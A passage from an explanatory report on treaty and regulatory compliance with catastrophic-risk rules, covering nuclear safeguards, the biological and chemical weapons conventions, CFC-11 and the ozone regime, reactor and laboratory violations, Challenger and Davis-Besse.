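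In other ways the games make cooperation look too hard. Players in the threshold experiments couldn't exclude anyone or fine those who broke a pledge, which governments can at least try to do. They also had little time to build trust. When Barrett and Dannenberg's students made a single choice with a threshold between 100 and 200, they had almost no chance of avoiding the loss. Hurlstone's players had a 42% chance of avoiding it with an even wider range, perhaps because they could watch each other for ten rounds. An uncertain threshold therefore weakens cooperation but does not always destroy it.

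The comparisons between versions of a game are more useful than the success rates, because a 42% success rate in a game is not a basis for predicting that 42% of treaties with an uncertain threshold will succeed. Students in Germany, a university community in Australia and adults recruited online all found it harder to reach a threshold when it was uncertain, and the theory gives a reason to expect the same of governments. It is therefore reasonable to expect that a treaty with an uncertain threshold will need penalties of its own.

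Most of the catastrophe games also test only one way that violations cause harm. Players' contributions add up towards a threshold, so one player can make up for another who gives too little. These games don't test cases where nobody else can make up for the violation, such as when a laboratory releases a virus.

In a game about single-violation harm, six players might have €40 each, and in every round each could take an extra €1, with a 1 in 100 chance that doing so destroys everybody's money. Taking it costs the player about €0.40 in expected losses and the group as a whole about €2.40, so each player is tempted to take it even though the group loses. If all six take the money in all ten rounds, the chance of ruin is 45%. Even then, each round has a 94% chance of passing safely, and after several safe rounds the players might well conclude that taking the money is harmless. Players in the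 threshold games, by contrast, could watch the total and see how far they still had to go.

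## The record of treaties against catastrophic harm

Governments have been breaking treaties against catastrophic harm for decades, and four of these treaties provide most of the evidence. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the other members' nuclear plants. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans weapons made from germs and toxins. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans poison gas and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam.

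| Regime and violator | Violation | Time hidden | How it came to light | Response | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: Iraq | Secret uranium enrichment | About 10 years | Inspections after a lost war | Inspectors dismantled the programme | No bomb |
| Nuclear: North Korea | Undeclared plutonium | About 3 years | Analysis of samples | Talks, a freeze, then sanctions | A new nuclear-armed state |
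| Nuclear: Iran | Undeclared enrichment work | About 17 years | An exile group, then inspectors | Sanctions, a deal, then air strikes | No known bomb, but missing uranium |
| Biological: Soviet Union | A large weapons programme | About 17 years | A leak, defectors and an admission | Private protests and a failed plan for visits | At least 66 deaths |
| Chemical: Syria | Hidden stocks and repeated attacks | Over 12 years for the stocks | Gaps in its accounts, then a change of government | Missile strikes, sanctions and lost voting rights | Hundreds of deaths or more |
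| Ozone: factories in China | Illegal CFC-11 | About 6 years | Measurements of the air | A Chinese crackdown | A slightly slower recovery of the ozone layer |

The times are approximate and end when outsiders had good evidence, although in several cases they had suspected something for years.

### How much cheating nuclear inspectors plan to miss

The IAEA's published inspection targets in effect accept some chance that a violation will go undetected. The main worry is diversion, which means secretly taking nuclear material out of peaceful use. Inspectors measure it in "significant quantities". The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines one as roughly the amount of material that could be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. The Nagasaki bomb contained about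 6 kg of plutonium, so a state that diverted slightly less than a significant quantity might still have enough for a bomb.

The inspectors also have goals for how soon they should detect a diversion of nuclear material. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary lists these goals alongside estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
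|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from most other forms | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In the first row, a state could have finished making the parts for a bomb three weeks before an on-time inspection. The estimates assume that the state already has working secret workshops, and they exclude the time needed to assemble the bomb. The agency may allow itself more time to inspect where it has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear work.

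The third target is the detection probability. The 2001 edition gives two levels for checks on nuclear accounts, 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"), and the 2022 edition adds a medium level of 50%. Inspectors use the chosen level to decide how many containers to measure. If a store holds N containers, a state would have to empty D of them to get a significant quantity, and β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft, the number to measure is

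n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Suppose a store has 1,000 containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each, so that D is 8.

| Chance of picking at least one empty container | Containers to measure |
|---|---|
| 20% | 28 |
| 50% | 83 |
| 90% | 251 |
| 99% | 438 |
| 100% | 993 |

Moving from 20% to 90% takes 223 more measurements, but moving from 90% to certainty takes another 742. An inspectorate with many stores to visit can reasonably stop at 90%, but 20% is harder to defend. By Becker's comparison, a 20% chance of discovery deters a government only if the penalty is more than five times what it hopes to gain, and a government that thinks it needs a bomb to survive may see no penalty as that large. Monthly checks at 20% would have a 93% chance of finding the theft within a year if the containers stayed empty, but the government might have built the bomb by then.

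Plants that handle plutonium as powder or liquid are harder still to inspect, because there are no containers to count. Suppose a plant processes 4,000 kg a year and its accounts have a measurement error of 20 kg (one standard deviation). If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have only about an 11% chance of noticing that 8 kg is missing. If they cut the chance of a false alarm to 1%, the figure the 2022 glossary gives as an example, their chance of noticing falls to about 3%. Cameras and seals can partly compensate for this.

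### Iraq and North Korea

In the 1980s, inspectors visited Iraq about twice a year to check its declared reactor fuel and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly enriching uranium, partly with the kind of giant magnets that American scientists had used during the Second World War. The agency's detection probabilities applied only to material that Iraq had declared. For plants that inspectors didn't know about, the chance of detection was close to zero, as it was for the Reedley warehouse. The inspectors found the programme in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the United Nations Security Council gave them the right to search almost anywhere.

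After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a rushed plan to take highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel and build a single bomb before inspectors could react. Coalition bombing interrupted the work in January 1991. Outsiders learned of the plan only in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

According to the 2022 glossary, discoveries of this kind led the agency to check whether a country's declaration is complete as well as correct. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which countries report more and inspectors can visit more places. Inspectors can also take swipes from walls and equipment, since microscopic particles can reveal work done years earlier.

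In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, on one occasion. Part of any plutonium from a reactor slowly decays into another element, americium, so the amount of americium in a sample indicates when the plutonium was separated. Analysis of samples quickly exposed North Korea, pointing to several separations over about three years.

The international response did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites and announced that it would leave the treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight years, but collapsed after American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated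 in 2025 that it had about 50 warheads. Inspectors have not been in the country since 2009, and in its safeguards report for 2019 the IAEA (2020) could report only that it was monitoring the programme and staying ready to return.

The inspection game assumes that a violator who is caught has to stop. A state can sometimes carry on after being caught, and the probability of detection then matters much less than what other states are prepared to do in response. Military action against North Korea, for example, would have put Seoul at great risk because the city is within range of North Korean artillery.

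### Iran

Other states did use force against Iran. An exile group revealed in 2002 that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and inspectors then found that it had concealed nuclear work since the mid-1980s. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The 2015 limit was 3.67%, and a bomb needs about 90%. The stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

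The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), describes the events that followed. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had breached its obligations by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and an agreement to restart inspections lasted only from September to November.

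Weiss (2026) reported in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* that Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and that inspectors were due to visit the next day. No one from the agency has ever been inside, and the plant's exact location remains unconfirmed.

A second war began in February 2026. In November the agency still could not locate 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The 2001 detection goal for highly enriched uranium was one month, and inspectors had by then gone about 17 months without checking it. In September the agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. This does not prove that Iran has diverted any material, and the agency says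 only that it cannot rule out diversion.

Before the strikes, inspectors were at Iranian sites almost every day and knew the size of the uranium stock to within a fraction of a kilogram. The bombing damaged the plants, but it also left inspectors without that knowledge. Supporters of the strikes can fairly answer that years of inspections had not stopped Iran from accumulating the uranium, and that the damaged plants can enrich less of it. But as The Business Times noted, military action followed the agency's findings twice in 18 months, and Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' authority as cover. A government that expects bombing to follow an inspector's report has a strong reason to keep inspectors out, much as a technician who expects harsh punishment won't report a skipped safety check.

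The two sides disagree about who must act first. At the board's November meeting, the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom insisted that no country can suspend its safeguards agreement on its own, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). The day before, Iran, Russia and China had declared that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended. Since February, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

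### A ban without inspectors

Nobody inspects for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members, who are supposed to submit voluntary declarations each year, but it has no binding verification system, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques : l'OTAN manque de transparence selon Dmitri Medvedev* (2026) explains. Diplomats spent years negotiating a verification system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of honest companies. This argument has some merit, since a laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and weapons and can destroy a culture in minutes.

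The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention but greatly expanded its weapons programme soon after signing. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

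This explanation lasted for more than a decade, though in 1980 American officials accused the Soviet Union of a breach. The American biologist Matthew Meselson, who had thought the meat story plausible, led a team to the city in 1992 and 1993 to check it. The team found that in early April most of the victims had been in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from the laboratory in the direction the wind blew on 2 April. Animals had died of anthrax along the same line up to 50 km away, a pattern that contaminated meat could not have produced.

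By then the programme was no longer secret. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, had defected to Britain in 1989, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Russia agreed that year to let British and American experts visit its sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, before they saw the main military laboratories. As a result, no outsider has been able to confirm that the whole programme ended.

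The death toll is a poor measure of how much danger the programme posed. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so the outbreak was limited to those who had breathed in the spores. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said that the programme also made smallpox in large quantities. If a smallpox laboratory in Sverdlovsk had lacked the same precaution, the first 66 victims might have infected others in a city of more than a million people.

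Governments still accuse each other of violations. The U.S. State Department (2025) listed China, North Korea, Iran and Russia under the convention in its annual compliance report. According to the Washington Times (2025), the report said that China's military continued research with possible weapons uses in 2024 and that work in the other three countries raised concerns. The report also repeated the department's earlier judgement that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes.

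Russia makes similar charges in return. In April 2026 its former president, Dmitry Medvedev, claimed that the West ran more than 300 secretive laboratories around the world, but he offered no supporting documents. Russia has also complained for years about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The United Nations said in March 2022 that it knew of no violation there, and that November the Security Council voted down a Russian proposal for an investigation, according to Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*. The newspaper added that such a dispute does not automatically lead to an international inspection.

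The American charges rest partly on secret intelligence, and Russia has an obvious wartime motive for making its own. Governments outside the dispute must judge the charges mainly by which accuser they trust. This also weakens deterrence, because a violator can dismiss a correct accusation as propaganda.

### Syria's two arsenals

The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, but Syria deceived them anyway. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by the American government's estimate. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation then destroyed, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

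Syria had not declared all of its chemical weapons. Inspectors soon noticed gaps and contradictions in its declaration, and in 2023 the OPCW still could not accept it as accurate and complete. The inspectors knew the declaration was wrong but could not find what was missing while the government that had hidden it remained in power. Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In May 2026, the OPCW disclosed that its staff and the new authorities had found a cache of undeclared chemical weapons, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). In June, Syria added a production plant, two storage sites and munitions to its declaration.

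In August, inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first destruction they had verified on Syrian soil since 2014. On 26 November, Shatta (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency, in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, that a first chemical missile had also been destroyed. The new government's account should be treated with caution because it wants to blame its predecessor, but the OPCW has confirmed the discovery and destruction of the bombs.

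Destroying 1,300 tonnes was a real achievement, and it is easy to imagine how much worse the civil war would have been otherwise. It did not end the attacks. The OPCW found that Assad's air force had used both sarin and chlorine, according to UNN's *Syria has begun destroying the remnants of Assad-era chemical arsenal* (2026). One attack with sarin in April 2017 killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The share of a stockpile that inspectors have removed is therefore a poor measure of safety when a single remaining bomb can kill dozens. (Chlorine adds a different problem, since every country needs it to clean water and no treaty could take it away.)

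Punishment was slow. The United States fired missiles at Syria in 2017 and 2018. Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria, its ally, and the OPCW's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, Wilfred Wan describes an inability to investigate attacks, identify those responsible and hold them to account in good time.

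The United States judged in 2022 that Iran, Myanmar and Russia, like Syria, had failed to keep their commitments (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*). Chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since countries began signing the convention in 1993 (Erath, 2026, *Time To Fund the OPCW*). Violations on this scale are terrible for the towns attacked, but civilisation can survive them because each attack kills people within a few kilometres and does not spread.

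### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

The ozone case went much better. Members of the Montreal Protocol reported that they had stopped producing CFC-11 by 2010. The gas was still leaking from old foam in buildings and refrigerators, but scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall a little faster each year. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. The best explanation was that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, and that somebody was making the gas again.

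Two kinds of evidence pointed to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used wind models and measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, which pick up polluted air from the mainland, to work out where the gas had come from. They found that emissions from eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year.

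Chinese authorities raided factories and closed illegal producers. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their pre-2012 level, and emissions from eastern China also fell sharply. The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement caused the fall, although some producers may have stopped for other reasons.

The illegal production went undetected for six years, which is a long time, but this mattered little because the harm was cumulative. At 13,000 tonnes a year, the extra gas came to about 78,000 tonnes, or around 1.5% of the roughly five million tonnes already in the atmosphere. The scientists who measured the later fall in emissions concluded that the world had probably avoided a substantial delay to the ozone layer's recovery. If the factories had been making a pandemic virus, detection after six years might have come far too late.

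Two other features made the violation easy to correct. CFC-11 lasts about 50 years in the air and mixes around the globe, so a few dozen stations can measure the world's total without anybody's permission. The violators were also companies trying to save money, not the Chinese government. Once the evidence was public, China had more to gain by closing a few factories than by protecting them. In North Korea, the Soviet Union and Assad's Syria, the government was the violator, and no higher authority could raid its facilities.

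### Resilience or luck

No violation of these treaties has yet led to a nuclear war or a man-made pandemic, and an optimist would conclude that the treaties can withstand cheating. In 1963, President Kennedy feared there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but today there are nine. Most countries kept obeying the rules after others had broken them, unlike the players who cut their effort as soon as one person let the group down. Inspectors also learned from failures such as the one in Iraq.

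However, much of what prevented disaster had nothing to do with the treaties. Iraq's nuclear program was cut short because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The spores that escaped at Sverdlovsk happened to be anthrax, which rarely spreads from person to person. If North Korea never uses its bombs, that will owe more to fear of retaliation than to a treaty it has left. These weapons were also hard to make. Iraq spent heavily for ten years without enriching enough uranium for one bomb.

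How each violation ended helps to separate the two explanations. CFC-11 is the only case in which monitoring exposed the violation and led to its correction, as a treaty regime is meant to do. Iraq's programme ended through military defeat, and inspectors could remove Syria's hidden weapons only after rebels had overthrown the government. The Soviet programme became public as the state was collapsing. In North Korea, inspectors found the violation but nobody could stop it, and in Iran the outcome is still unknown. The record therefore supports the optimist well where companies do cumulative harm, but only weakly where a government runs a secret weapons programme.

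This comparison is somewhat unfair to the weapons treaties, because their successes are mostly countries that never started a weapons programme. South Korea and Taiwan did start nuclear programmes but gave them up under American pressure, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty made easier to justify. Nobody knows how many other governments considered building a bomb and decided against it because inspectors would probably find out. Those governments are hard to distinguish from ones that never wanted a bomb or were relying on an ally's.

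The biological convention has been in force for 51 years, but as calculated earlier, about that many years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the annual risk is 0.1% rather than 1%. The difficulty of making biological weapons is also only a temporary protection. If techniques improve until a small team can do what once took thousands of people at Biopreparat, the past decades will be a poor guide to future risk.

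### The violations nobody found

Somebody discovered all of these cases. If each secret biological programme had a 30% chance of coming to light, three known programmes would suggest about ten in total. Nobody knows the real percentage, and the programmes that stayed hidden were probably smaller, more careful, or run by governments that never fell. The times in the first table have the same bias, because a violation that is still secret has no end date. The average violation may therefore last much longer than the known ones did.

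South Africa's nuclear programme suggests how much a state can hide. The government secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Other countries had suspected the programme but had no confirmation until President F. W. de Klerk announced it in 1993. Building the bombs did not violate the treaty, because South Africa had not yet joined, but a member might have been able to hide the same kind of programme.

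The more secret biological programmes there have been without a catastrophe, the safer each one looks, but the limit on their total risk stays the same. If there have been only three, we can rule out only a risk above 63% per programme, at 95% confidence. If there have been 30, we can rule out a risk above about 10%. The larger number of programmes offsets the lower limit for each, so a government that learned of 27 more would have no reason to relax.

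Known violations are also more harmful than typical ones, because harm is one of the ways that violations come to light. The Sverdlovsk laboratory drew attention because it killed people, and a laboratory with better filters might have gone unnoticed.

The ozone regime is the only one under which scientists can estimate the size of violations they haven't traced. Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40% to 60% of the rise in CFC-11 to eastern China. Nobody has identified the source of the rest, which possibly came from regions without monitoring stations nearby. Scientists knew that this gap existed and roughly how large it was because they could measure the total in the air, which they can't do for smallpox kept in a sealed flask.

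## The record of hazardous sites

Licensed sites are easier to study than secret weapons programmes, because inspectors visit them regularly and can count at least some violations. Reactors, airlines, missile bases and high-security laboratories all have rules meant to prevent disasters, and people at all of them break those rules. Some of their regulators have also put a number on the risk they will accept.

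### Risk limits in numbers

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates chemical plants, factories and other workplaces. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure came from ministers' judgement that the risk from the installations on Canvey Island, by the Thames, was just tolerable after improvements.

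For individuals, HSE would also normally tolerate an annual risk of death of no more than 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, and it regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the upper and lower limits, a company must keep the risk as low as is reasonably practicable.

A limit on the risk from each site does not limit the total risk. If Britain had 1,000 sites exactly at the limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, it should expect an accident that killed 50 or more people about once every five years. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations. If the criterion were extended so that an accident with ten times as many deaths had to be ten times rarer, the limit for an accident that killed a million people would be 1 in 100 million a year. A 1% annual risk of a pandemic that killed a million people would be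 a million times that limit.

HSE has been reluctant to enforce the part of its system closest to catastrophic risk. According to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely "societal" risk, the risk of many deaths in one accident rather than the risk to any one person. It asked companies to take low-cost or reasonably priced precautions voluntarily.

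The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares the risk from a reactor with risks people already face. It adopted two numerical objectives in 1986, according to its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from all other accidents, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. These risks are hard to calculate for each plant, so the agency mostly uses two simpler benchmarks, one for severe damage to the reactor core and one for a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave.

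The United States has 95 reactors in the NRC's oversight programme, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. If every one of them were exactly at the benchmarks, the earlier formula for repeated risks would give these results:

| Event | Benchmark for one reactor, per year | Chance of at least one among 95 reactors in a year | Chance over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
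| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 61% |
| Large early release | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9% |

These results follow from the benchmarks and are not estimates of how dangerous American reactors are. Core damage also doesn't necessarily kill anyone. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, but the reactor building contained nearly all the radioactive material.

The two health objectives measure the risk to an average person near the plant, not the total number of people an accident could harm, so a reactor beside a city could meet them as easily as one beside a village. In 1980 the agency's advisory committee proposed giving extra weight to rare accidents that kill many people at once, but the 1986 objectives do not include this. They also leave out contaminated land, and the commission decided against adding a goal for it in 2001 and again after the Fukushima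 accident.

Under the 1986 policy, a company that meets every benchmark must still comply with regulations, and the commission later insisted that the benchmarks are ["goals" and not limits]. Suppose a reactor's estimated risk of core damage is 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the benchmark. If its staff skip a required test of an emergency generator, they still commit a violation. Staff at another reactor could follow every rule, and the reactor could still miss the benchmark because of its location or design.

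Widespread rule-breaking can also make the risk estimate wrong. The advisory committee noted in 1987 that the methods then in use covered mainly a plant's design and neglected how well people ran it. A plant's estimated risk could therefore meet the benchmark while skipped tests and poor repairs raised its true risk well above that level.

### How the nuclear regulator grades violations

The NRC's enforcement policy sorts violations by how much harm they did or could have done, whether they hindered inspectors, and whether they were wilful.

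| Grade | Actual or possible consequences | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Level I | Serious | Formal notice and possibly a fine |
| Level II | Significant | Formal notice and possibly a fine |
| Level III | Moderate | Formal notice and possibly a fine |
| Level IV | Slight, but more than minor | Usually a record in the inspection report and no formal notice |
| Minor | Less than Level IV | No enforcement action and normally no record |

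Inspectors give most violations at reactors a colour instead of a level. Green is the least serious, followed by white, yellow and red.

A company with an approved system for correcting faults can avoid a formal notice for a Level IV violation only if it enters the problem in that system and fixes it within a reasonable time. The violation normally must not be wilful, and it must not be a repeat that NRC inspectors had to find. Companies must correct even minor violations, and a violation that a company refuses to fix no longer counts as minor. The agency therefore forgives many violations but requires all of them to be corrected, so its leniency differs from the tolerated rate of violations in the economic theory.

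Nearly all recorded violations at reactors receive this lenient treatment. In the financial year that ended in September 2025, the NRC recorded 364 violations at Level IV or green, about four for each reactor, and issued formal notices for only two of them, according to its *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. Another nine violations were more serious, two at Level III and seven white, and none was rated higher. In one of the white cases, staff at the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey had failed to promptly find and fix a water leak into the lubricating oil of an emergency generator.

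Fines are rare and small across everything the NRC regulates, including hospitals and companies that use radioactive materials. In 2025 the agency took 71 escalated (more serious) enforcement actions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). Only 12 included a proposed fine. These fines totaled $203,400, or about $17,000 each, and none was against a reactor company. The NRC takes the large share of actions without fines as a sign that most companies find and correct their own violations.

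A $17,000 fine is trivial to a reactor company. The company has much more to fear from a shutdown order, which can cost it around $1 million a day in lost electricity sales. The small fines are therefore poor evidence that mild penalties are enough to deter violations at a site where the regulator cannot order a shutdown.

The agency is much stricter about wilful violations, which include deliberate ones and careless disregard for the rules. It says it "cannot tolerate" them, because its inspectors depend on honest records and answers. Two of the 12 fines in 2025 involved wilful conduct.

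The official count of violations at US nuclear plants will probably fall whether or not behaviour improves. In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved changes that, with others already made or proposed, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Inspectors will also document fewer findings of very low significance because of a new test for what counts as a minor problem. The agency cited 25 years of safe operation and found that inspectors discovered very little in some inspections that took many hours.

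Twenty-five years of safe operation at about 95 reactors is roughly 2,400 reactor-years. By the rule of three, this record only rules out a core-damage risk above about 1 in 800 per reactor per year, which is more than ten times the benchmark. The agency's records of small faults are better evidence because there are hundreds of them every year, but the new system will make those records thinner.

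### How often people break the rules

Airlines have some of the best figures, because trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and note what the crew does. *On Error Management* (2000), by the psychologist Robert Helmreich, reports on such audits at three airlines. Observers saw at least one error on 68% of flights. More than half of the errors were deliberate violations, such as running through a checklist from memory.

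| Type of error | Share of all errors | Share of that type with consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate violation | 54% | 2% |
| Slip in following a procedure | 29% | 23% |
| Poor decision | 6% | 43% |
| Poor communication | 6% | 11% |
| Lack of skill or knowledge | 5% | 69% |

Violations made up 54% of the errors but only about 7% of the errors with consequences, meaning something like flying at the wrong altitude rather than a crash. An airline that counted only violations would therefore learn little about its most dangerous mistakes.

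The violations still matter, because a skipped checklist may be a sign of a careless crew even when it does no harm. In later audits, crews who deliberately broke procedures also handled other errors worse. The true rate of violations was probably higher than the observers recorded, since pilots presumably behave better when a stranger is watching.

Laboratories have much poorer figures. American organisations that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which the government calls select agents, must report every theft, loss or release. A "release" includes any event that might have exposed a worker, such as a needle going through a glove. Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012), in *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States*, counted 639 reports of releases and 88 of losses between 2004 and 2010. Eleven workers caught an infection, and none of them died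 or infected anyone else. About 10,000 people had access to these agents each year, so there was roughly one infection a year for every 6,400 people with access.

The Federal Select Agent Program has since published annual totals. For 2015, it counted more than 200 releases among just under 300 registered organisations, over twice the yearly average in the earlier study. Laboratories may have become more careless or more honest about accidents, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

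None of these figures measures how often people break rules, because a glove can tear while a technician follows every rule, and a violation can occur without a release. The reports also omit the number of experiments, so nobody can use them to calculate how often experiments go wrong.

Blacksell and colleagues (2024), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched published reports and found 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes of a pathogen from a laboratory. These counts can't be turned into a worldwide rate, because nobody knows how many people worked with pathogens in those years or how many infections went unpublished.

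A few escapes reached the public. In 2004, researchers at an institute in Beijing caught SARS, a severe lung disease, and the outbreak grew to nine cases. One researcher's mother died. In 2019, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, in north-western China, used expired disinfectant on its waste gas, and bacteria that cause brucellosis drifted over the neighbourhood. More than 10,000 people later tested positive. An inspector who found the expired disinfectant before the escape might well have graded it a minor violation. The outbreak stayed local because brucellosis seldom spreads between people.

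### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas burned through one of the joints.

Engineers had seen damaged O-rings on earlier shuttle flights. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster found damage after four of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or warmer and after every colder launch. It was 36°F (2°C) when Challenger took off. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching. NASA officials disputed the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it.

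In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process that led to the launch the "normalization of deviance". The original design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. When the shuttle returned safely with damaged rings, engineers calculated how much damage a ring could survive and accepted anything less. Each safe flight made the damage seem more normal, and the next decision started from the new standard. Yet 24 safe flights were only enough to rule out a risk of disaster above about 12% per launch.

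Vaughan concluded that managers had largely followed NASA's procedures for accepting a known risk, though she had expected to find them breaking safety rules to keep to the schedule. An auditor who counted violations might have found very few, because NASA had gradually changed what it considered acceptable.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about 15 cm deep in the steel lid of the reactor. Boric acid had leaked from a cracked nozzle and eaten through the metal. Only a stainless-steel lining, at most about 1 cm thick, was left there to contain cooling water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

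Staff had seen warning signs for years. Boric acid had collected on the lid, and they kept replacing air filters clogged with rust. In 2001 the NRC asked plants with similar nozzles to inspect them by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring. The agency drafted an order to close the plant but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later found that a wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced this decision.

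Nobody was hurt, but NRC analysts later estimated that the plant's condition had created about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage in a year, 60 times the benchmark. FirstEnergy paid a $5.45 million fine to the NRC and $28 million to avoid prosecution, and admitted that employees had misled the agency about earlier inspections. The plant stayed closed for two years, which cost around $600 million, and the two penalties together came to less than 6% of that.

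### Live anthrax in the post

In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland discovered that a sample of supposedly dead anthrax from the US Army contained live spores. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, which irradiated spores to kill them and sent them to other laboratories for research. Investigators found that Dugway had been sending out live spores for more than ten years. Nearly 200 laboratories across all 50 states and nine foreign countries had received suspect material, either directly or from another laboratory.

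No one is known to have fallen ill, although more than 20 people took antibiotics as a precaution. Investigators tested 33 batches that Dugway still had in stock and found live spores in 17. Dugway had tested its batches after irradiating them, but the tests missed the surviving spores.

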